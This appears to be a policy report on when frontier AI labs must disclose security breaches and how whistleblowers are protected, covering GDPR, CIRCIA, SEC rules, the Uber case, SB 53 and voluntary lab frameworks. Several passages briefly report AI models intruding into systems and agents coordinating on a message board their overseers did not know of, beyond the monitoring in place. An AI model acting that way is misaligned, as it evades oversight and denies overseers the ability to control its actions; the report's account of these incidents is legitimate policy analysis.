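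Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the company responsible for the data must tell a national data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, so it has some time to check an alarm before the 72 hours begin. It can send the details in stages. It must also record every breach, including those it does not report, and the authority can ask to see the record.

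Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, but it sets no number of days. The company doesn't have to notify them if the data was unreadable to the thief or if the company has since removed the high risk. If notifying each person would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective. This is one of the few legal rules that can require a lab to announce a breach publicly.

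The GDPR covers many breaches that California's statute leaves out. The Mixpanel data included no passwords or identity numbers, so its exposure would not normally require a notice to Californians. The data is personal data under the GDPR, however, and OpenAI itself warned of convincing fraudulent messages, so it is hard to argue that the users faced no risk.

A company that violates either article can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 33 by extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

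### Notices owed to employees

California's statute protects residents of the state and the GDPR protects individuals, whether or not they are customers. Employees, former employees and job applicants therefore have the same rights as customers when an intruder gets into human resources records. These records are often more sensitive than a customer list because employers need identity numbers, bank details and sometimes health information.

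A lab may have to write to its staff about a break-in that it can lawfully keep from the public. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives chose to tell employees that a hacker had stolen research discussions. If the hacker had also taken the Social Security numbers of employees in California, the company would have had to tell them.

The required notice is fairly narrow. California prescribes headings such as "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved", but the second covers only the recipient's own information. An employee could learn which of her identity documents a thief copied without being told that he also took model designs the same day.

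### CIRCIA, which is not yet in force

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, would require companies to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

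CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and has missed several deadlines since. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. Until then, CISA encourages private companies to report but can't use this law to require them to.

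The large labs would almost certainly fall under the draft. It covers companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, that exceed the government's size limit for a small business. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The final rule may be narrower, because companies and members of Congress objected that the draft was too broad. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* adds that the draft relies on sector descriptions that officials wrote for other purposes, many of them in 2015. Officials could not have had frontier labs in mind that year, but even a narrower rule would need unusual wording to exclude companies that sell software to much of the economy.

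CIRCIA can apply even if the intruder took no personal data. According to National Law Review, an incident qualifies if it actually jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information on a system and its effects are "substantial". The theft of a frontier model's weights should meet that test. The copying of internal discussions might too, although a lab could argue that the effects were not substantial.

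The reports would be confidential, so the public would not learn of a breach directly. CISA could use them to warn other likely targets, and it could subpoena companies that fail to report. Companies would also have to keep incident records for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). This would help investigators who ask about a breach long afterwards, as senators did in 2024.

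Some labs may already have to report certain incidents within 72 hours because of their defence work. Contractors that hold sensitive military information must tell the Pentagon about incidents affecting it. This duty comes from the contract and doesn't cover the lab's other work.

### The SEC's four business days

Companies that report to the SEC must publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The deadline is four business days after the company decides the incident is material, not after it discovers the breach.

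The rule requires a company to decide without unreasonable delay after discovery, so that it cannot gain time by putting off the decision. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would hamper the response.

The rule covers any information on systems the company owns or uses, including a supplier's systems, so unlike the breach statutes it can apply to stolen research. It is also less predictable, because whether a breach is material depends on the company as well as the theft. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so a $50 million repair bill would equal about six and a half hours of revenue. Investors would care much more about a theft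 that gave a rival the company's best model, even if the repairs cost nothing.

The US attorney general can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120. Any further delay requires action by the SEC. The theft of model weights is an obvious case for a delay. A lab has to request one, normally through the FBI, so it can't withhold a breach from investors on these grounds without telling the government.

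In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to abolish the rule, arguing that public filings conflict with confidential reporting to the government, according to LexBlog. Their concern is reasonable, because an announcement within four days can alert other attackers while the company is still repairing its systems. But if a breach is reported only confidentially, shareholders may buy and sell without knowing about it. In April 2026 the associations again asked the SEC to repeal or narrow the rule, along with a separate requirement to describe cybersecurity risks in annual reports, as Gharia (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*.

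The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is sympathetic to deregulation. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of disclosure requirements. The SEC has also proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. If Anthropic did so, investors would depend more on Form 8-K for news of a breach between reports.

### Which labs have listed

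Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have been public companies for years. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, so it must now follow Item 1.05.

OpenAI remains private. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). On 4 November, Greg Brockman said he thought the company would probably be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*, 2026). Until it lists, OpenAI does not have to file a Form 8-K after a breach, even one that any investor would consider important.

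A stock-market listing also makes it harder for a lab to tell its staff about a breach. An employee who learns of a material breach before it is made public has inside information and is not allowed to trade on it. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares from the first day of trading. If executives announced a serious theft at an all-hands meeting, as OpenAI's did in 2023, they would have to stop everyone there from selling shares until the company had told the public.

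Anthropic's new shareholders have limited power to respond to bad news. The seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Other shareholders can still sell their shares, or sue if they think the company misled them.

### Past breaches in a prospectus

A company preparing to list must describe the material risks of investing, and it must not leave out facts if doing so would make its statements misleading. It doesn't have to provide a complete history of its breaches. But a warning about what hackers "could" do can mislead if they have already done it. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on this ground. The company had warned that it might have security flaws without mentioning one it had already found in its Google+ social network.

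About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic filed the prospectus after Cathedral had reported breaking into the company's sales and human resources systems, but the coverage doesn't make clear whether the prospectus mentions the break-in. An omission would probably have mattered less than usual, because the Washington Post published the story on the day of the filing, more than three weeks before investors bought the shares, though Anthropic could not have counted on a newspaper to inform them.

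When OpenAI goes public, its lawyers will have to consider the 2023 intrusion again. By then it will be old and widely known, so its details may no longer be material. But a filing that mentions the theft of research secrets only as a future risk would still describe the company's past poorly, because it would leave out the intrusion.

### When concealment becomes a crime

Failing to send a breach notice usually leads to fines or lawsuits. In 2016, Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, did more than fail to send one, and a jury later convicted him of two crimes. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), describes what he did.

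The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices how companies protect consumers' data, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach when hackers struck again in October 2016. Joe Sullivan, a cyber executive at Uber, had presented the company's security programme to the agency and testified about encryption. The hackers found Uber's access keys in its private code on GitHub, much as another hacker had found one in its public code two years earlier. They downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also took the details of 57 million customers.

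Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber had encrypted its stored data, although some of the data the hackers took was unencrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

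The jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony and not reporting it to the authorities. For obstruction, prosecutors had to prove that the investigation was pending, that Sullivan knew about it and that he corruptly tried to impede it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that withholding information is obstruction only if the person withholding it has a duty to disclose it. The judges did not decide that question, because no one disputed that Uber had such a duty, and they concluded that the jury could not reasonably have convicted Sullivan without also finding that he caused Uber to violate it. An executive therefore can't use the fact that the duty belongs to the company as a defense.

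The judges also rejected the argument that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful, because Uber could not authorise a break-in after it had happened. This matters to every lab with a bounty programme. Cathedral tested Anthropic under rules published in advance, but Hacktron reached OpenAI through a forum that the company's programme excluded, and paying Hacktron afterwards did not authorise what it had done there. However, Hacktron reported its own work, and no report suggests that OpenAI lied to an investigator about it.

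The appeals court upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. He petitioned the Supreme Court on 12 March 2026, according to the court's docket, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). His lawyers were still pressing for a review in June, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

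OpenAI's silence in 2023 looks different, since nobody has publicly accused its executives of paying the hacker or misleading an agency. Silence carries more legal risk once an investigation begins. The obstruction statute also covers congressional inquiries, such as the one Senator Hawley opened into OpenAI in September 2026. A deliberately false answer to such an inquiry about an earlier breach could be a crime, even if the company had no duty to report the breach when it happened.

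### Four breaches and their deadlines

Suppose a Californian lab with staff and users in the EU discovers a breach on the morning of Monday 7 December 2026. The lab has signed the EU's Code of Practice and holds no defence contract. If it is a listed company, it decides on Monday 14 December whether the breach is material. The table shows who the lab must tell under the laws then in force, including the AI laws.

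| What the intruder took | People whose data it was | Government | Investors, if the lab has listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research discussions, as in 2023 | Nobody | Nobody | By 18 December, if material |
| HR and sales records | Californians by 6 January, if the records held identifiers such as Social Security numbers; Europeans without undue delay, if their risk is high | A European data-protection authority by 10 December, unless a risk is unlikely; California's attorney general by 21 January at the latest, if the lab notifies more than 500 Californians | By 18 December, if material, which is doubtful |
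| Model weights, with no injury | Nobody | The EU's AI Office by 12 December | By 18 December, since the theft is almost certainly material |
| Customers' names and e-mail addresses, from a supplier | Europeans without undue delay, if their risk is high; no Californians | A European data-protection authority by 10 December, unless a risk is unlikely | By 18 December, if material, which is unlikely |

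An unlisted lab that loses its research discussions does not have to tell anyone outside. The GDPR might apply because the messages would contain employees' names, but if the breach is unlikely to put those employees at risk, the lab only has to record it internally. OpenAI could therefore keep an intrusion like the one in 2023 from outsiders as lawfully today as it did then. A listed lab would at least have to decide whether the breach was material to investors, and a loss of details about an unreleased model could well be.

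Whether a breach of HR or sales records requires notice depends on details that outsiders rarely have. Cathedral saw salaries and job offers at Anthropic. California's statute would not require notice for these unless the same records contained protected identifiers. If they did, Anthropic would normally have had until early November to write to the people affected. Anthropic could also argue that the researchers' access was authorised because they were working under its bounty rules, though this argument would be weaker if they broke those rules, as Anthropic complained they did.

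A lab's model weights, the most valuable thing it owns, can be stolen without the lab having to tell any American official, because SB 53 requires a report only when there is an injury and the breach statute covers only personal data. The EU's five-day reporting deadline may not apply if the lab has not yet released the model in Europe. In that case, an unlisted lab could lawfully tell no one about the theft.

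When a supplier loses customers' contact details, the lab's deadlines normally start when the supplier tells it about the breach. The table assumes the supplier did so on 7 December, but the supplier may have known for weeks by then. The GDPR requires a supplier that handles data for a lab to report a breach without undue delay, but sets no fixed number of days. The supplier's first message may not start the lab's 72-hour deadline if it does not make clear that the intruder reached the lab's data.

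If CIRCIA had been in force in the form CISA proposed, the lab would also have had to report the stolen weights to CISA by 10 December. It would probably have had to report the research discussions too, if it considered their loss substantial. A break-in by bounty researchers might be exempt, because Congress excluded incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner.

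## What employees may say about security lapses

OpenAI's executives told staff about the 2023 intrusion but kept it from the public, so many employees knew something they were not free to repeat. An employee in that position who thinks the company handled a breach badly can complain to a manager or director, report it to a public authority, talk to a journalist, or say nothing. Silence alone is not a crime, because misprision (one of the offences of which a jury convicted Uber's security chief) requires an act of concealment as well as a failure to report.

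An employee's legal position depends mostly on whom they tell about a security lapse. US law gives some protection to employees who go to the authorities and almost none to those who go to the press. But the public heard about the 2023 intrusion only because two people spoke to the New York Times.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Lab employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. These agreements tend to cover anything the company has not published, so news of a security breach is confidential even if it contains no technical details. The company can fire an employee who reveals it and sue her for breach of contract.

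Trade-secret law applies to an employee whether or not she has signed anything. It protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method can remain a trade secret after a hacker has copied it, because it may still not be generally known. The fact that a break-in happened is much less likely to be a trade secret. An employee who tells a reporter only that a hacker got in therefore mainly risks losing her job and being sued for breach of contract. If she describes the stolen method, she could also face a trade-secret lawsuit or, in a serious case, prosecution.

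The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US law of 2016, protects an employee from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not require that the violation be her employer's. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime, so the protection appears to cover an employee who gives the FBI details of a hack that her employer has not reported.

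The exception protects an employee only from trade-secret claims, so she needs a whistleblower law to challenge a dismissal. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists.

A regulator can demand documents and sometimes order changes, but the public may not learn what an employee reports to it. CalMatters notes that incident reports under SB 53, whether from employees or companies, are exempt from public-records requests. An employee who wants customers or legislators to know about a breach may see going to the press as the only option.

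### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner took his concerns to OpenAI's board. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people cited in the Reuters report published by NDTV. He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, which would in effect make OpenAI's discoveries China's too. In his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had first shown the memo to a few colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly found it helpful.

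Aschenbrenner then gave the memo to some board members. Reuters reports that he did so later in 2023, after the theft of details about GPT-4. He said that a major security incident prompted him to share it. It is unclear whether the two accounts refer to the same incident, because he may have joined OpenAI too late to have written a memo before the forum hack.

According to Aschenbrenner, the executives were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for it. He said someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. Warnings about such espionage can be unfair to Chinese-born colleagues, but directors are supposed to supervise the executives, and they can hardly do so if employees aren't allowed to tell them about risks.

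OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says the company told him it would only have warned him if not for the memo. The stated reason for his dismissal was a leak. Morris cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI accused him of leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a document about the safety and security measures that future AI would need. He says he had checked it for sensitive material and sent it to three outside researchers for comment.

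OpenAI told the New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of the Times article, reports that Aschenbrenner called the dismissal politically motivated and that the company said its leaders had reached a different conclusion about security.

Outsiders lack the records that would settle this. Both sides may be partly right, since a company can have a genuine complaint about a leak and punish it more severely because the employee had already annoyed executives. Even if OpenAI had admitted that the memo was the reason, Aschenbrenner might have had a weak legal claim. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, but poor security at a private company is often legal.

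### Later warnings at OpenAI

Others at OpenAI shared Aschenbrenner's concerns. In the November 2026 report on NDTV, Reuters' five sources said that some staff had long argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. One complaint was that anyone with access to the monorepo, the code repository that Hacktron's researchers later reached, could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it.

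OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only part of its code and no critical details of its models. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. The reply mostly describes OpenAI's current defences, but the complaints go back to 2022, so it does not show that the employees were wrong at the time.

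A second group of warnings preceded the attack on Hugging Face. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

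OpenAI has said that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about its agents' message board. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they do not contradict this, but they suggest that some executives had months to improve the monitoring that might have revealed the board. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, told the Times that OpenAI took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The two employees had already written to some of the most senior people in the company, so another channel would have helped them only if it reached someone who could overrule those executives.

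In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had talked to someone outside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected them of telling an external AI-safety researcher about its models' internal designs. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with this person. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels".

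The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand and control. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

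OpenAI had good reason to investigate, because model designs are among a lab's most valuable algorithmic secrets. Anthropic has since agreed to give staff of the research organisation METR access much like an employee's, but excluded model architectures because they might leak. A lab can therefore invite outside scrutiny and still guard its designs, although outsiders then cannot judge a warning about those designs.

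### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's agreements

A non-disparagement agreement restricts people more than a confidentiality agreement does, because it forbids criticism even when the facts are public. Someone bound by one could break it just by calling the company's security poor.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down in May 2024 after press coverage.

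In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff raise concerns openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would also not retaliate against employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Companies have most reason to resist the last commitment,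 because it lets an employee decide that the internal process has failed. The signatories tried to limit the harm from such disclosures by asking employees not to release confidential information unnecessarily.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could require employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting. An SEC rule, which also applies to private companies, forbids anyone to stop people from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule would not help an employee who wanted to report a breach that had nothing to do with investors.

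OpenAI insisted it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025). It had already told US senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. The changes made it safer for former employees to criticise the company, but current employees still have to keep breaches confidential.

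### What SB 53 protects

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected some employees who report dangers that are not illegal. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The statute's text, on the legal website FindLaw, lists whom she may tell:

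- California's attorney general, including through an existing whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

Journalists and outside researchers are not on the list. Nor is Cal OES, the state office that receives the companies' own incident reports.

A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear who meets this description. A court might include everyone who works on information security or only some members of the safety team. The institute quotes a definition of such incidents that includes access to model weights leading to lost property. This definition is broader than the one for companies' reports, and it strengthens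 the case for including security staff. Contractors are excluded because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected illegality to a government agency or a superior. The institute points out that the law now covers reports of SB 53 violations. Any employee may therefore tell the attorney general that a large lab has made materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or has failed to follow its published safety framework. This could help after a breach, because these frameworks must cover the security of unreleased model weights.

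A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. These rules suit disputes in which the lab and the employee give different reasons for a dismissal. The three safety researchers probably count as covered employees, and their internal warnings about designs that are hard to control might qualify as reports of catastrophic risk. If they could show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them over the messages alone.

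A court can also order temporary relief, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk to a lab.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, is much better suited to security lapses. It would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse that could allow someone to acquire the most advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". An employee would not have to show that anyone might die, or even that a theft had taken place.

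The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act. Anyone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if there was no final decision within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, with double back pay, interest and compensation. No contract could waive these rights.

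Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but find several gaps. For dangers to the public, the bill protects only reports that the company failed "to appropriately respond", which gives employers an easy defence. The clause on security vulnerabilities has no such condition, so other gaps matter more for breaches. The bill does not explicitly protect foreign staff's visas or unvested shares, which can be worth more to a lab employee than her salary. It may also leave out people at independent evaluation organisations, who can see a lab's weaknesses without working for it. It does not protect public disclosure, even after an authority has ignored a report.

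The bill is not law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

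### Protection in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 has no such protection for relatives, although in many San Francisco area couples both partners work in AI. People can report violations to national authorities or through the European Commission's AI Office, which has an anonymous reporting tool.

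The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. A person may go public if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the matter properly. These rules are close to the last request in the "right to warn" letter. But the report must concern a violation of EU law, and the protection comes from the national laws of the member states. An employee in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but would struggle to use those laws against an American employer.

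### An engineer who knows of a theft

Suppose an engineer at a privately held AI lab in California works on speeding up training. At a staff meeting, she learns that a hacker has copied notes on the lab's best unpublished method. The executives have told neither the FBI nor the public. She fears that a foreign rival now has the method, but she knows of no immediate danger to anyone's life.

SB 53 is of little use to her. She probably isn't a covered employee, since her job is to speed up training. Even if she were, the law counts a catastrophic risk only if it comes from the developer's own work on a model, or from its storage, use or deployment of one, and the risk from a rival's future model is too remote to qualify. The lab has not broken SB 53's reporting rule either, because nobody has been hurt.

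The engineer has a better chance under the general law if she reports the hacker's crime. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who discloses a violation of law, and its text does not require that the employer committed it. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian* (2015), a California appeals court applied the section to a woman who lost her job at a dental practice after telling the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. On that reasoning, the engineer would have a good claim to protection if she told the FBI about the theft. The trade-secret exception would let her describe the method if investigators needed to know what the hacker had taken.

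An employee's report of the security lapse itself would give the FBI much of what OpenAI's executives chose not to report in 2023. The law is less likely to protect a complaint about the executives' silence, because that silence was probably legal. Few engineers would notice this distinction without a lawyer.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so an employee of a listed lab could also tell the SEC if she reasonably believed that the company was illegally hiding a material breach from investors. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, while OpenAI's still lack it.

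The federal bill would cover her most directly. A lawyer for the lab might argue that notes about a method are not "AI technology", which the bill defines as a working system of some kind. She could answer that the bill also covers lapses that *could* expose such a system, and that a hacker who reached the notes might have gone on to reach the system itself. But she would find this harder to argue if he had entered a chat service with no connection to the models.

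In Europe, she would need to show reasonable grounds to believe that the lab had violated the AI Act. Article 55 requires labs to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, which arguably doesn't cover research notes. None of the American laws would protect her if she went to a newspaper.

### Internal reporting channels

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of the law. The developer must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report is not shared with any officer or director accused in it.

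The quarterly rule gives staff an official route to the board, whereas Aschenbrenner had to find his own. But a report made just after one quarterly summary may not reach the board for almost three months, which is far too slow if an intruder is still in the systems. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, the law requires only good faith from an employee who uses the channel, but to be protected if the company discovers who she is and retaliates, she must show that she had reasonable cause for her belief.

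OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line predates the law. Transformer describes the company's published whistleblowing policy as general, with few specific guarantees. It also objects that OpenAI's legal team runs the reporting channels, since the same lawyers would defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. A director or an outside firm could receive the reports first, though the lawyers would still need to hear about a possible breach of the law.

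Anthropic was about to publish its own policy when Transformer's article appeared. The company had already promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff anonymously report violations of that policy, which included its security standards. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

Little is known about how often employees use these channels. No figures for the Integrity Line are public, although Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked OpenAI for them in 2024. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust the line. Anonymity also protects employees less when only a few people know about a breach. If six engineers are handling an intrusion and one of them reports that the company is hiding it, the executives can probably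 guess who it was.

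## Voluntary commitments and the case for and against telling the public

The frontier labs have also published their own rules for managing dangerous models, which go beyond what the law requires. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so their omissions can matter outside the labs that wrote them. The frameworks cover at length what a lab should do before it releases a model, but contain very little about whom to tell after a break-in.

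### What the labs have promised

None of the main voluntary documents is known to commit a lab to telling a specific outsider about an intrusion by a fixed date. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. Its closest promise concerns violations of the policy itself. If an employee reports a violation and Anthropic confirms that it happened and that it involves a material safety risk, the company will promptly notify its board and "may provide public notice".

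Many thefts would not trigger this promise, because a hacker can get in even when the company has followed its policy. That is especially likely if the hacker works for a state, because the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining its "ASL-3" protections, which the company did not design to stop the most capable state attackers. The standard also doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. It used to exclude only those whom a state had compromised, but Anthropic extended the exclusion to all of them in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

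Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering anything material to its analysis of catastrophic risk, which would presumably include stolen weights. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. An incident the day after that date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, because the policy requires earlier updates only for certain new models.

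The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to publishing test results for major releases and periodic summaries of security audits. An audit summary can describe weak defences without mentioning that somebody breached them. The disclosure framework that OpenAI published in September 2026 comes closer to a promise to disclose incidents, but OpenAI wrote it in response to intrusions by its own models, so it may not apply to a human hacker like the one in 2023.

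The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It sets no deadline for doing so. The commitment depends on what the model can do, so the theft of a model would not by itself lead to a report.

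Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities that are unique to frontier AI. The agreement clearly covers new ways of making models ignore their safeguards, but arguably not flaws in ordinary sales software, like those that Cathedral used against Anthropic, even if every member uses the same program. The Forum's public description of the agreement includes no deadline for sharing.

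Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported three terms: internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might well ask about past breaches, but the reported terms don't require companies to notify outsiders of a breach, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

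If a lab announces every intrusion while its rivals stay silent, it will look like the least secure, so it has a reason not to promise more on its own. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has said that common federal standards make sense for incident reporting. Cimino was defending a draft bill that would override parts of state law, which thezvi considered unacceptable.

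### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, shows what a lab may disclose when it has promised to be open without specifying which facts it will share. It describes an incident from April 2026 in which contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, they obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

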